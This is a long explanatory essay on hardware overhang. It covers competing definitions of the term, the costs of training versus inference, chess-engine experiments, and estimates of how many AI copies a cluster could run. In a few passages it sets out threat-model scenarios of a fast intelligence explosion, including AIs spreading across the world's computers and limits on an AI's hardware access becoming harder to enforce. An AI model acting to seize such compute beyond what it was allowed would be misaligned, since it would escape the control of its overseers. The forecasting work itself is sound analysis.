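# Hardware overhang: whether cheaper and faster hardware for running AI could cause sudden jumps in capability

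## What hardware overhang means and what it takes to run a model

Hardware overhang, or compute overhang, is a situation in which more computing hardware is available than current AI software uses. A change in software or policy could then quickly increase what AI systems can do or how many of them are running. The idea matters in AI forecasting because steady progress gives companies, governments and safety researchers some time to react to each new ability, while a sudden jump may not. By 2010, some writers were arguing that the software for human-level AI might arrive only after hardware had become abundant. Today the term often appears in debates about whether a pause in AI development would backfire.

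The easiest case to test is a narrow one, in which a trained model stays the same but the hardware running it becomes ten times cheaper or faster. The question is whether the model's behaviour can change abruptly. It has learned nothing new, so any difference has to come from how many copies are running, how long each one works on a problem, or how soon it finishes. A related worry is that cheaper hardware would bring into use models so large that nobody can afford to run them today.

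### Training a model and running it

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over an enormous amount of writing. The pieces are called tokens, and each is roughly three quarters of an English word. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and it does not change the weights. Engineers measure the computation used in training and inference in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

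Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from the research group AI Impacts, guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and that the model could run on about 8. Even if these rough figures are off by a factor of several, a developer that has just finished training a model has enough chips to run hundreds of copies of it. The commenter added that the gap widens with model size. A model three times larger takes only about three times as much computation to run but about nine times as much to train, because developers also train it on about three times as much text.

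During inference, a model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the model's weights from memory and do the arithmetic that produces the token, then repeat the process with that token added to the text. Reading the weights often takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, often limits how fast the model writes. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the usual separate memory is not a bottleneck for some newer chips, which are built around SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself.

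Operators usually serve many requests together in a batch. The chips read the weights once and apply them to every request in the batch, which makes each token cheaper to produce. Batching doesn't make answers arrive sooner, and in a large batch they may arrive a little later. Each request also needs its own working memory, the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that they don't have to be recomputed. The cache grows with the text. A thousand agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps) can share one set of weights, but their caches still take up memory, so operators can run out of memory well before they run out of processing capacity.

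### Cheaper is different from faster

If the cost of inference falls tenfold, an operator with the same budget can run ten copies instead of one, let one copy reason ten times as long about each task, or switch to a larger model. The second option increases inference compute, the computation spent on a task while a trained model runs. The third option means using different weights, so it belongs with the worry about oversized models. None of the three makes a single copy think faster. A copy writes its reasoning one token after another, so if it writes ten times as much at the same speed, the user waits ten times as long. An operator can pay for some extra speed by shrinking the batch or splitting the model across more chips, but only up to a point.

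If hardware runs a model ten times faster, a chain of reasoning that took ten hours takes one, whatever it costs. Announcements of new chips tend not to distinguish this kind of speed from total output. A machine that produces ten times as many tokens per second may be serving ten times as many people at the old speed, or one person at ten times the speed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), separating a mind that does what a human does, only faster, from a collective of many smaller minds. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a set of reading notes on that chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the search. A group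 needs a task that splits into parts, loses effort to communication, and cannot finish any single piece of work as fast as a quick individual can. Grace concludes that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. That seems right as long as thinking is the slow part of the job. If a model spends most of its time waiting for laboratory results, generating tokens faster helps little, and ten cheap copies running ten experiments may well be more useful.

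### Four uses of one term

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use the term in several incompatible ways. When Stein-Perlman asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considers this meaning useless because arbitrarily good methods could train such an AI on very little hardware. A claim that there is "enough" hardware is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which methods are available. Stein-Perlman recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time. One commenter listed seven other things they used the term for.

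Four uses do most of the work in the debate, and short names help to keep them apart.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for a situation in which, by the time someone writes the software for a powerful AI system, enough hardware already exists to run many such systems. The first system would then probably be followed soon by a great many more. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI is costly and stays rare. Chips already doing other work count as part of the overhang if their owners can divert them to running the AI.

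Stein-Perlman suggests the scale-up use as the standard definition, so that there is an overhang to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". Larger increases take longer. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the delay for renting GPUs at about zero years. Cloud companies will often rent a customer hundreds or a few thousand GPUs for weeks or months, enough for a training run of around 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Building a new chip factory takes four to five years and costs about $300 billion.

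In the better-algorithms use, the surplus exists because present software uses the chips inefficiently. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, cites a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tried to measure the same surplus in chess by simulating 10,000 matches with Stockfish 8, a modern chess program, while reducing the number of positions it could examine, and then matching the results to the speeds of old machines. Stockfish reached the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. The largest gap was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress,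 or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation. A chess program based on a neural network did worse on slow machines, so the figure may not apply to today's AI, which also relies on neural networks.

In the stored-up sense, a hardware overhang builds up while training is limited. Chips keep getting better and more numerous during that time, so developers can immediately train much larger models when the limit ends. *Cruxes for overhang* measures this surplus in orders of magnitude of training compute.

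| Use | The question it answers | What could rise suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies | When a powerful system first exists, how many of it can run? | The number of systems at work |
| Scale-up | How much larger could the next training run be, and how soon? | The ability of the next model |
| Better algorithms | How much more could existing chips do with better software? | The ability, or number, of systems per chip |
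| Stored-up hardware | If a limit on training ends, how far do developers leap? | The ability of models trained after the limit |

Only the many-copies use closely fits a model with fixed weights. The scale-up and stored-up uses concern models that nobody has trained yet, and the better-algorithms use changes the software. Evidence for one use is therefore weak evidence for another, but writers easily switch between them. *Measuring hardware overhang* first defines the term as sufficient compute with poor algorithms, and a few sentences later uses it for an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most intellectual work) that is expensive to build and cheap to run on many slow machines. The chess results are relevant to the first definition, but they don't show how many copies of an AGI would run.

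People can agree on the facts about the chip market in 2026 and still disagree about whether there is an overhang, because they define the word differently. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Someone using the scale-up sense can rightly call that an overhang, since the leading companies could outbid other users for the rest. Someone who takes the word to mean spare chips can rightly say there is no overhang, because the chips are in use, and can point to the rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices that the same article reports.

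Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) uses "overhang" even more loosely, for everything that was ready before ChatGPT appeared in 2022: chip factories that could switch products, digitised text, and office work already done on computers. Newman thinks demand is now using up that reserve faster than factories can add to it.

### Measuring a jump

One way to measure how sudden a jump is comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would predict. It measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. The companion page, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, gives an example with linear growth. A quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That is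 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Computing hardware tends to improve by a constant factor each year, so the sum needs logarithms. If the trend multiplies a quantity by *r* every year, then after *t* years it has grown by *r<sup>t</sup>*. Setting that equal to a gain of *g* gives

*t* = ln(*g*) / ln(*r*).

At a trend of 1.4 times a year, a tenfold gain would take *t* = ln(10) / ln(1.4), or about 6.8 years. If the gain comes one year after the last data point, the discontinuity is 5.8 years.

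The answer depends heavily on which trend one picks. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Newman says the cost of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold each year.

| Trend | Growth per year (*r*) | Years of progress in a tenfold gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar of chip | 1.3 | 8.8 | 14 times |
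| The worked example | 1.4 | 6.8 | 29 times |
| World stock of AI compute | 3 | 2.1 | about 59,000 times |
| Capability per dollar | 10 | 1.0 | 10 billion times |

The last column is there because AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial only if it equals at least ten years of progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred. By that standard, a chip that cut costs tenfold overnight would not qualify on any of these trends. The threshold suits a study that also covered ships and bridges, but AI now changes so much in a year that a two-year jump could catch regulators and safety teams badly unprepared. It therefore seems more sensible to report the number of years than whether a jump meets the threshold.

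The method subtracts the years that actually passed, so if progress stops for a century and then all the expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. This matters for the stored-up use because a leap after a pause could be very abrupt for the people living through it and still count as zero if it only brought AI back to the old trend line.

The Stockfish experiment suggests that chess programs of the 1990s left up to ten years of hardware progress unexploited. Yet AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. Programmers seem to have closed the gap gradually. A large overhang makes a sudden jump possible, but only if something allows programs to exploit the unused hardware progress all at once.

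Whether progress jumps also depends on which quantity is measured. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a new audio player. Its makers can easily and cheaply copy it onto many machines, but the quality of the world's audio players does not jump, because each copy only replaces a slightly worse player and people who already have the older one switch gradually. Similarly, a tenfold fall in the price of inference equals 8.8 years of progress on the chip-price trend, but it may have almost no effect on which tasks a model can finish. The effect could be larger if ten times the reasoning turns most failures on those tasks into successes.

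## The view that late software would meet abundant hardware

The many-copies use of the term is linked to an argument that the later human-level AI arrives, the more abruptly things will change. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented this argument at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. Shulman was then at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, and Sandberg was a researcher at Oxford.

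*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with a forecast by AI researchers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff. They expected computers as powerful as the human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and the software for human-level AI to follow within another two decades, before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of a talk on the paper, Sandberg notes that critics usually attack the second step, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to write an intelligent program. Shulman and Sandberg worked out the consequences both if the critics were wrong and if they were right.

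If hardware is the last missing piece, researchers know roughly what to build and are waiting for a computer big enough to run it. The first human-level AI appears as soon as the richest project can afford it. It runs on one of the world's largest computers, and the project has almost nothing left for a second copy. The AI may start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress speeds up. But each further copy has to wait for more hardware, so at first the explosion goes no faster than available hardware grows.

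If software is the last piece to arrive, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving for years while researchers are stuck. When someone solves the software problem, an ordinary budget buys far more computing than one such AI needs, so its owner can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg assumes that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware it has, so the surplus would make the intelligence explosion bigger and faster.

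Someone who is optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg adds that it looks hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. This argument should trouble anyone who finds the difficulty of AI software reassuring, because that difficulty would delay the transition but also make it sharper. A late transition would also catch people off guard, since after decades of disappointing results few institutions would still be funding protection against a breakthrough.

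Sandberg considered slowing the improvement of chips, but asked who would want to. Another option was to speed up brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a working copy of it as software. Sandberg hoped that hardware would be the last piece emulation needed, but conceded that if neuroscience took longer, emulations would also arrive when there was already a surplus of hardware.

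### Counting the copies

A small model shows how large the surplus could be. Take a fixed budget, and start the clock at the moment when that budget could first run one copy of the system, if only the software existed. Hardware per dollar doubles every *T* years, and the software arrives *D* years after the clock starts. The budget then runs

*N* = 2<sup>*D*/*T*</sup> copies.

With *T* = 2 and *D* = 10, there have been five doublings, so *N* = 32. With *D* = 0, hardware came last and there is one copy. The table adds a slower rate of 30% a year, Epoch AI's figure for improvement in the cost-effectiveness of AI chips.

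| Delay in the software (*D*) | Copies if hardware doubles every 2 years | Copies if hardware improves 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | about 6 | about 4 |
| 10 years | 32 | about 14 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | about 190 |

The same budget would run 32 copies in year ten even if the software had been ready in year zero, but people would have seen the number of copies double every two years, with time to adjust to each doubling. The delay removes that time and produces a single jump equal to *D* years of hardware progress. After the first day, the number of copies again doubles every *T* years, from a higher starting point.

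The model assumes a fixed budget, although a working human-level AI would attract money at once. It counts copies but leaves out any gain in speed. Most seriously, it measures time from when a computer could first run the software and leaves out the computing needed to produce that software, which can be much greater.

A commenter on a discussion of chess programs pointed out that KataGo, a modern Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while barely searching ahead, and that older programs running on large clusters could not match it. An old computer might have run KataGo's neural network, but nobody could have trained the network on computers of that age. Much of the apparent delay in Go software was therefore time spent waiting for hardware. The chips that a developer has left over from training are a separate surplus, which exists even when the software is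 not late (*D* is zero).

### Bostrom and Byrnes

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the idea under the name "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) described a more dramatic version. If the algorithms prove extremely hard to find while chips keep improving, AIs could spread across the world's computers until they outnumber people, and might think thousands or millions of times faster than humans. Speedups that large would require a long delay. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years and a millionfold in 40. AIs could outnumber people after a shorter delay, because they would be running on all the world's computers and not just on what one project's budget could buy.

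In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom included the overhang in a general account of how fast a human-level AI might far surpass humans. According to Grace's reading notes *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the rate of improvement equals "optimization power" (the effort applied) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of getting more intelligence from more effort). Hardware could lower recalcitrance, since a project might grow by several factors of ten just by buying more machines. Recalcitrance could also fall if one last key insight arrived when everything else was ready. Bostrom concluded that the transition was more likely to take minutes to years than decades.

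Grace's *Superintelligence 27* (2015) summarises Bostrom's policy conclusion that faster progress in chips is probably bad on balance. It would bring machine intelligence sooner and with a larger overhang, leaving less time to respond and making it harder to limit how much hardware an AI can access. Cheap hardware would also give small projects a better chance of building machine intelligence first, and Bostrom expected them to care less about safety. In favour of faster progress, Bostrom counted the greater chance that a single power would end up in charge and could prevent a dangerous race.

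The most developed recent version is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025). Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a much more powerful kind of AI to come from an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The human brain is proof that such a core can exist. Because the new kind of AI would need far less computing than today's, Byrnes thinks it could emerge suddenly, in one place, in an unprepared world.

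This is Shulman and Sandberg's second case with a very large *D*, and the growth of language models makes *D* larger still. Every data centre that a company builds to serve chatbots could later run Byrnes's algorithm. Byrnes's argument also doesn't require any of those chips to be idle, because they can be fully busy with methods that waste most of what they could do. The reply that hardware never lies unused therefore has less force here than against the 2010 version.

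### What the chess experiments found

Chess is the easiest place to check whether software lags so far behind hardware, because its ratings go back decades. The LessWrong user hippke, who ran the 2020 Stockfish experiment, redid the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021).

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player 100 points ahead can expect to score about 64%. Stockfish 8 was rated 3,302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. hippke played it against a copy of itself with half the thinking time and recorded how many points the copy lost. hippke repeated this, halving the time each round, down to about 4,300 positions per move, and then matched each step to a year using Stockfish's speeds on real processors of different ages. The first version of the analysis had used general speed ratings, which fit chess less well.

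According to the new figures, Stockfish reaches Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997, three years later than first reported. Chess programs running on the home computers of their own day didn't reach that level until about 2006. That still leaves an overhang of about ten years at its widest.

The rerun also shows that extra hardware helps a program much less when it already has plenty. Cutting the computation to a sixteenth lowered Stockfish's rating by 97 points at the top of the range and by 899 at the bottom. The overhang argument concerns programs that already have plenty of hardware, so a surplus would add very little to their performance.

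In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave reasons not to read such results as pure progress in software. Newer programs suit bigger computers, he pointed out, so a comparison on modern machines overstates their advantage over older ones. The newer programs may also contain knowledge that only big computers could have produced, such as tables of solved endgames and rules of thumb learned from enormous numbers of games. Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for testing the new program on old hardware and the old program on new hardware.

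hippke attempted the missing half in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The first try, with a program from the 1990s called Rebel 6, failed because Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which shows that Rebel is worse but not by how much. hippke then compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one, while good home processors had become only about eight times faster over the same period. Better algorithms explained 50–70% of the gain in rating and faster hardware the rest. hippke tested only very short games, of 30 seconds or less, so the split may differ in serious play.

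Endgame tables matter little. They add about 50 points by hippke's estimate, and hippke left them out of the 2021 tests. The learned rules of thumb are harder to dismiss. Stockfish's developers test changes to the program by playing thousands of fast games, and programmers in 1994 did not have enough computing power to do that. They probably could not have developed something like Stockfish, even though their computers could have run it. The ten-year figure is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the overhang that anybody could have used at the time.

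Several commenters also doubted that chess is a good guide to AI in general. People study chess because it has a long and steady record, which a field can have only if no single discovery changed everything. One commenter mentioned problems for which a single paper had cut the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

### Whether the software would arrive all at once

Chess programmers closed their ten-year gap gradually. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since 1951, when Alan Turing published the first program able to play a full game. The copies formula instead assumes that the software is useless until year *D* and complete the day after. If a partly working version is worth running in year three, people will run it then, and the hardware surplus will start to shrink.

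AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* extends the point to general AI. In narrow tasks, programs have usually taken a long time to go from weak human level to strong human level. A general system that combined many such skills, each improving at its own pace, probably wouldn't cross that range much faster. The article also suggests that general AI might be different, because hardware may have driven progress in board games, while progress in general AI may depend on algorithms, which could improve in larger jumps. hippke's results count against that explanation, at least for recent chess, where algorithms supplied half or more of the gain between 2013 and 2021 in small steps.

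Readers of Bostrom's book had a similar argument in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*. One objected that a project on its way to human-level AI would already have used every easy source of improvement, including hardware and the text of the internet, so little would be left for a spurt. Another suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that it doesn't work at all until suddenly it does. The same reader recognized that this weakens the case for an overhang, which was supposed to explain a jump in progress but now depends on a jump in software.

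Byrnes accepts that burden and proposes that the jump would come from finding the core of intelligence. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* saw no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI within five or ten years, even if language models stall, since neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. The commenter granted that language models might invent a better approach, but presumably only after they had overtaken human researchers. By then the world would hardly be as unprepared as Byrnes describes.

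That objection is strong against a confident forecast but less so against a warning. Failing to find something for a long time is only modest evidence that it won't turn up soon, and Sandberg argued that the years before a late breakthrough would look just like this.

### Whether current chips would suit it

The surplus matters only if the new algorithm runs well on existing chips. Byrnes doubts that GPUs would be the ideal design but expects them to work well enough after some adapting by programmers. GPUs began as graphics chips, after all, and now run many kinds of program. He thinks programmers would do this work early, while the new approach still looked unimportant. Another participant in that discussion agreed but thought the work could take years if the algorithm first appeared in a very inefficient form.

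If the new algorithm fits the hardware badly and needs *m* times as much computing power, the number of copies falls to 2<sup>*D*/*T*</sup>/*m*. A tenfold penalty turns 32 copies into about three, which cancels the effect of between six and seven years of delay. The penalty was much smaller in hippke's 2020 tests, where a chess program built on a neural network needed about twice the computation of Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a Pentium processor from the 1990s. A factor of two cancels a single doubling. Too little memory can be a bigger problem than too little speed, because a program that runs ten times too slowly still runs, while one that doesn't fit in memory may become too slow to be useful. Byrnes's scenario allows for a larger penalty than the 2010 argument does, because it supposes an algorithm that needs very little computing.

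### The weak link between hardware and intelligence

Shulman and Sandberg spent a sizeable part of their talk on whether better hardware makes AI perform better. They found only a weak connection in many fields, though chess, computer vision and text processing had benefited. Since 1970 computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved to match. Sandberg blamed serial bottlenecks, steps that have to follow one another. AI needs rare insights, and researchers have to wait for the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Sandberg wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working for ten years.

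This evidence supports one half of the argument but weakens the other. If hardware does little to produce the software, the software may well come late, and *D* will be large. But if a billionfold increase in hardware achieved so little, it isn't obvious why another factor of 32 should achieve so much as soon as the software works. The best answer is that a human-level AI would turn computing into useful thought in a way that earlier programs could not. That seems right for work that divides easily, such as answering customers' letters, where 32 copies would do 32 times as much. In research, the copies would run into the same bottleneck that held up the humans. A single mind running 32 times faster would get past some of it, but hardware that has become cheaper without becoming faster only makes it possible to run more copies.

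The evidence is also old. Since 2010 language models have improved largely because developers trained bigger ones on more chips, so performance now tracks hardware much more closely than in the fields Shulman and Sandberg surveyed. By their reasoning, this suggests the first case, in which AI arrives when developers can only just afford the hardware for it, and then grows with the hardware. In 2010 that growth meant doubling about every two years. Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 implies a doubling in under eight months, so growth would now be fast even in this "gradual" case.

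An intelligence explosion might not need new hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, considers AI systems that can do all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Each improvement in software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to further improvements. A companion report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, measures this feedback with a number *r*, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above one. This number falls as the easy improvements run out, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. The main objection is again Sandberg's bottleneck. The AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a large training run can take months.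 Forethought replies that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. That reply works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but an idea that shows its value only in the largest models still has to wait for a large run.

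## The view that one trained model becomes millions of fast workers

Once training ends, the chips it used can run many copies of the new model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described the result as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI does research at expert level and costs about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's present chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

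### How many copies a training cluster can run

In this section, *N* stands for the number of weights in a model, *D* for the number of tokens it trains on, and *T* for the length of the training run in seconds. To read or write one token, the chips use each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2*N* FLOP. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust every weight. The whole run therefore takes about 6*ND* FLOP, and a cluster that finishes it in *T* seconds performs 6*ND*/*T* FLOP per second. If the cluster is equally efficient when it runs the finished model, it can write

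(6*ND*/*T*) / 2*N* = 3*D*/*T* tokens per second.

In the time that training took, the cluster can write three times as much text as the model trained on, whatever the model's size. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days, that is about 5.8 million tokens a second, or 145,000 copies writing 40 tokens a second each.

The number of copies grows as developers train on more text. Tom Davidson, now a researcher at Forethought, estimated that GPT-4 could run as 300,000 copies, each writing ten words a second, and expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each later generation. The tenfold growth follows from the formula because he assumed that each generation would train on ten times as much data.

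An estimate based on the number of chips used for training can be much higher. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each GPU can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with a model of that size, so the whole cluster could generate 48 million tokens a second, enough for 1.2 million copies running at 40 tokens a second each.

The two results differ by a factor of about eight, mostly because they are based on clusters of different sizes. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumes that developers get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 24,000 H100s could train a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens in about eight days. A cluster that fast can run about 12 times as many copies as one that needs 90 days. The chips reach only about 28% of their top speed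 when generating text, which reduces the factor to about eight. The figure of 1.2 million is therefore based on a cluster far larger than this model needed.

### What each copy needs in memory

The formula covers arithmetic but leaves out the memory that each copy needs for its KV cache. Suppose a model has 100 trillion weights, a size that some people compare to the human brain, and each cache is only 1% as large as the weights. At one byte per weight, a cache takes up one terabyte, so a million copies need a million terabytes. An H100 holds about 90 gigabytes, so the caches alone would fill about 11 million H100s. Dean expected Nvidia to offer a chip with 768 gigabytes in 2027. That would reduce the number of chips to about 1.3 million, still more than 50 times the size of Meta's cluster.

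Training largely avoids this problem. The training text already exists, so the chips can work on many of its tokens at once. A model writing new text can't do this, so the chips stay busy only if they serve a large batch of copies. Keeping an H100's arithmetic units fully occupied can take as many as 1,000 copies. If the copies' caches don't fit in memory, the chips spend much of their time idle, and the assumption of equal efficiency fails.

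Prices give a rough idea of the loss for ordinary requests. In 2024 OpenAI charged about three times as much for a token its model wrote as for one it read, and Anthropic charged about five times as much. If writing is three to ten times less efficient than reading, the 145,000 copies fall to between 15,000 and 48,000. The number is probably lower for agents, because they keep long records of their work. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, while humans used 1.4 trillion. Most of what the agents processed was text they had already seen, and keeping it available takes up KV cache.

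Still, the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The memory objection lowers the estimated number of agents a good deal, but it doesn't set a fixed limit.

### Estimates of copies and workers

Forecasters usually estimate the number of workers by dividing the available compute by the compute one worker needs, and they disagree mostly about how much one worker needs. The table shows how much this changes the result for a developer that trains a model in 2030 over 100 days with about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, roughly 10,000 times what GPT-4 took. Except where the compute per worker is based on the human brain, one worker means ten words a second, which is generous for a person's reading, writing and thinking combined.

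| Assumption about the cost of a worker | Workers in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in proportion to training compute, starting from GPT-3 | about 8,000 |
| The same, starting from GPT-4 | 52,000 to 518,000 |
| The model has 100 times GPT-4's weights, and the developer has chips equal to 102 million H100s | about 20 million |
| A worker needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, an estimate for the human brain | about 22 million |
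| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | about 6 billion |

The highest figure is almost 800,000 times the lowest. The lowest is too low because it assumes that the ratio of training cost to running cost stays where it was for GPT-3. Under the formula, the 2030 model would then train on the same amount of text as GPT-3, about 300 billion tokens, which developers passed long ago. The highest figure assumes that 10,000 times more training adds nothing to the cost of a token. That seems optimistic, though GPT-4 did cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release. All the rows assume that the AI uses its tokens or computation as well as a person would. If it needs 1,000 tokens where a person needs one, an estimate of 20 million workers falls to 20,000.

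Dean's forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. By the end of the year, the leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its compute. Dean's more detailed table lists 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second, which is less than half the output of a million copies at 50 times human speed. The calculation starts from memory bandwidth, so it already accounts for the caches.

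It also estimates how much total output falls when each copy runs faster. Dean imagines a 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, running a model with 10 trillion weights. The weights take 5 terabytes, and about 11 are left for caches, enough for 440 copies if each keeps 20,000 tokens. A thousand such chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If the operator instead spreads the model over groups of ten chips and gives each group only ten requests, the same hardware runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls by a factor of about 15. An agent that keeps 200,000 tokens needs ten times as much cache, so each chip in the first arrangement could run only 44 copies.

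A lot of the growth in this forecast comes from software. Dean projects that the best model will shrink from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. Cheaper chips alone could not achieve this.

Estimates of present capacity involve less guesswork. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates how many human workers GPT-5 could match. It puts OpenAI's hardware for running models at the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. After comparing what those chips could produce with ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion messages a day, it gives a central estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to about 80 million workers. But on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems,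 GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour of human work, which implies between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gives about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The same hardware would supply only about 100,000 workers if each needed as much computation as a human brain.

The 7 million copies can do only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do. If a job includes an essential task that the model can't do at any price, adding copies won't complete it. Epoch AI also points out that the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than 7 million, while the leading AI companies employ about 10,000 people. The copies could therefore add little to the economy as a whole but an enormous amount to AI research.

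*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) bases a newer estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. AI chips need this fast memory, and its scarcity limits chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the estimate implies enough hardware to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. It covers chips worldwide, while the 2025 estimate covered one company.

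Even large errors in these counts may not shift the dates much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that if operators used all of a year's growth in inference compute to run more efficient models of the same ability, they could run 25 times as many copies. At that rate, if an estimate is ten times too high, the number of copies would reach it less than nine months later than expected.

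The number of AI workers does not necessarily leap on the day a training run ends. OpenAI was already using about 44% of its compute to run models in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a new model mostly takes over chips from the old one. Running the new model on the training cluster too might double or triple the number of workers. A sharper change would come if the new model could do something valuable that the old one could not, because millions of copies would gain that ability within days.

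### If expert work is expensive at first

These counts also depend on a capable copy being cheap to run. Models often do better when they reason for longer or make more attempts, so developers may first match top human experts by spending heavily on inference compute, in which case they will be able to run only a few expert-level copies at first.

Suppose a developer has compute worth $15 million an hour, a top researcher costs $300 an hour, and an AI of equal ability costs ten times as much for the same work. The developer can run 5,000 of these AIs at once. Because they work about four times as many hours as people do, they do the work of about 20,000 researchers. That would be a large laboratory, but far fewer researchers than the tens or hundreds of millions that some earlier estimates implied for the first AI able to outdo top experts.

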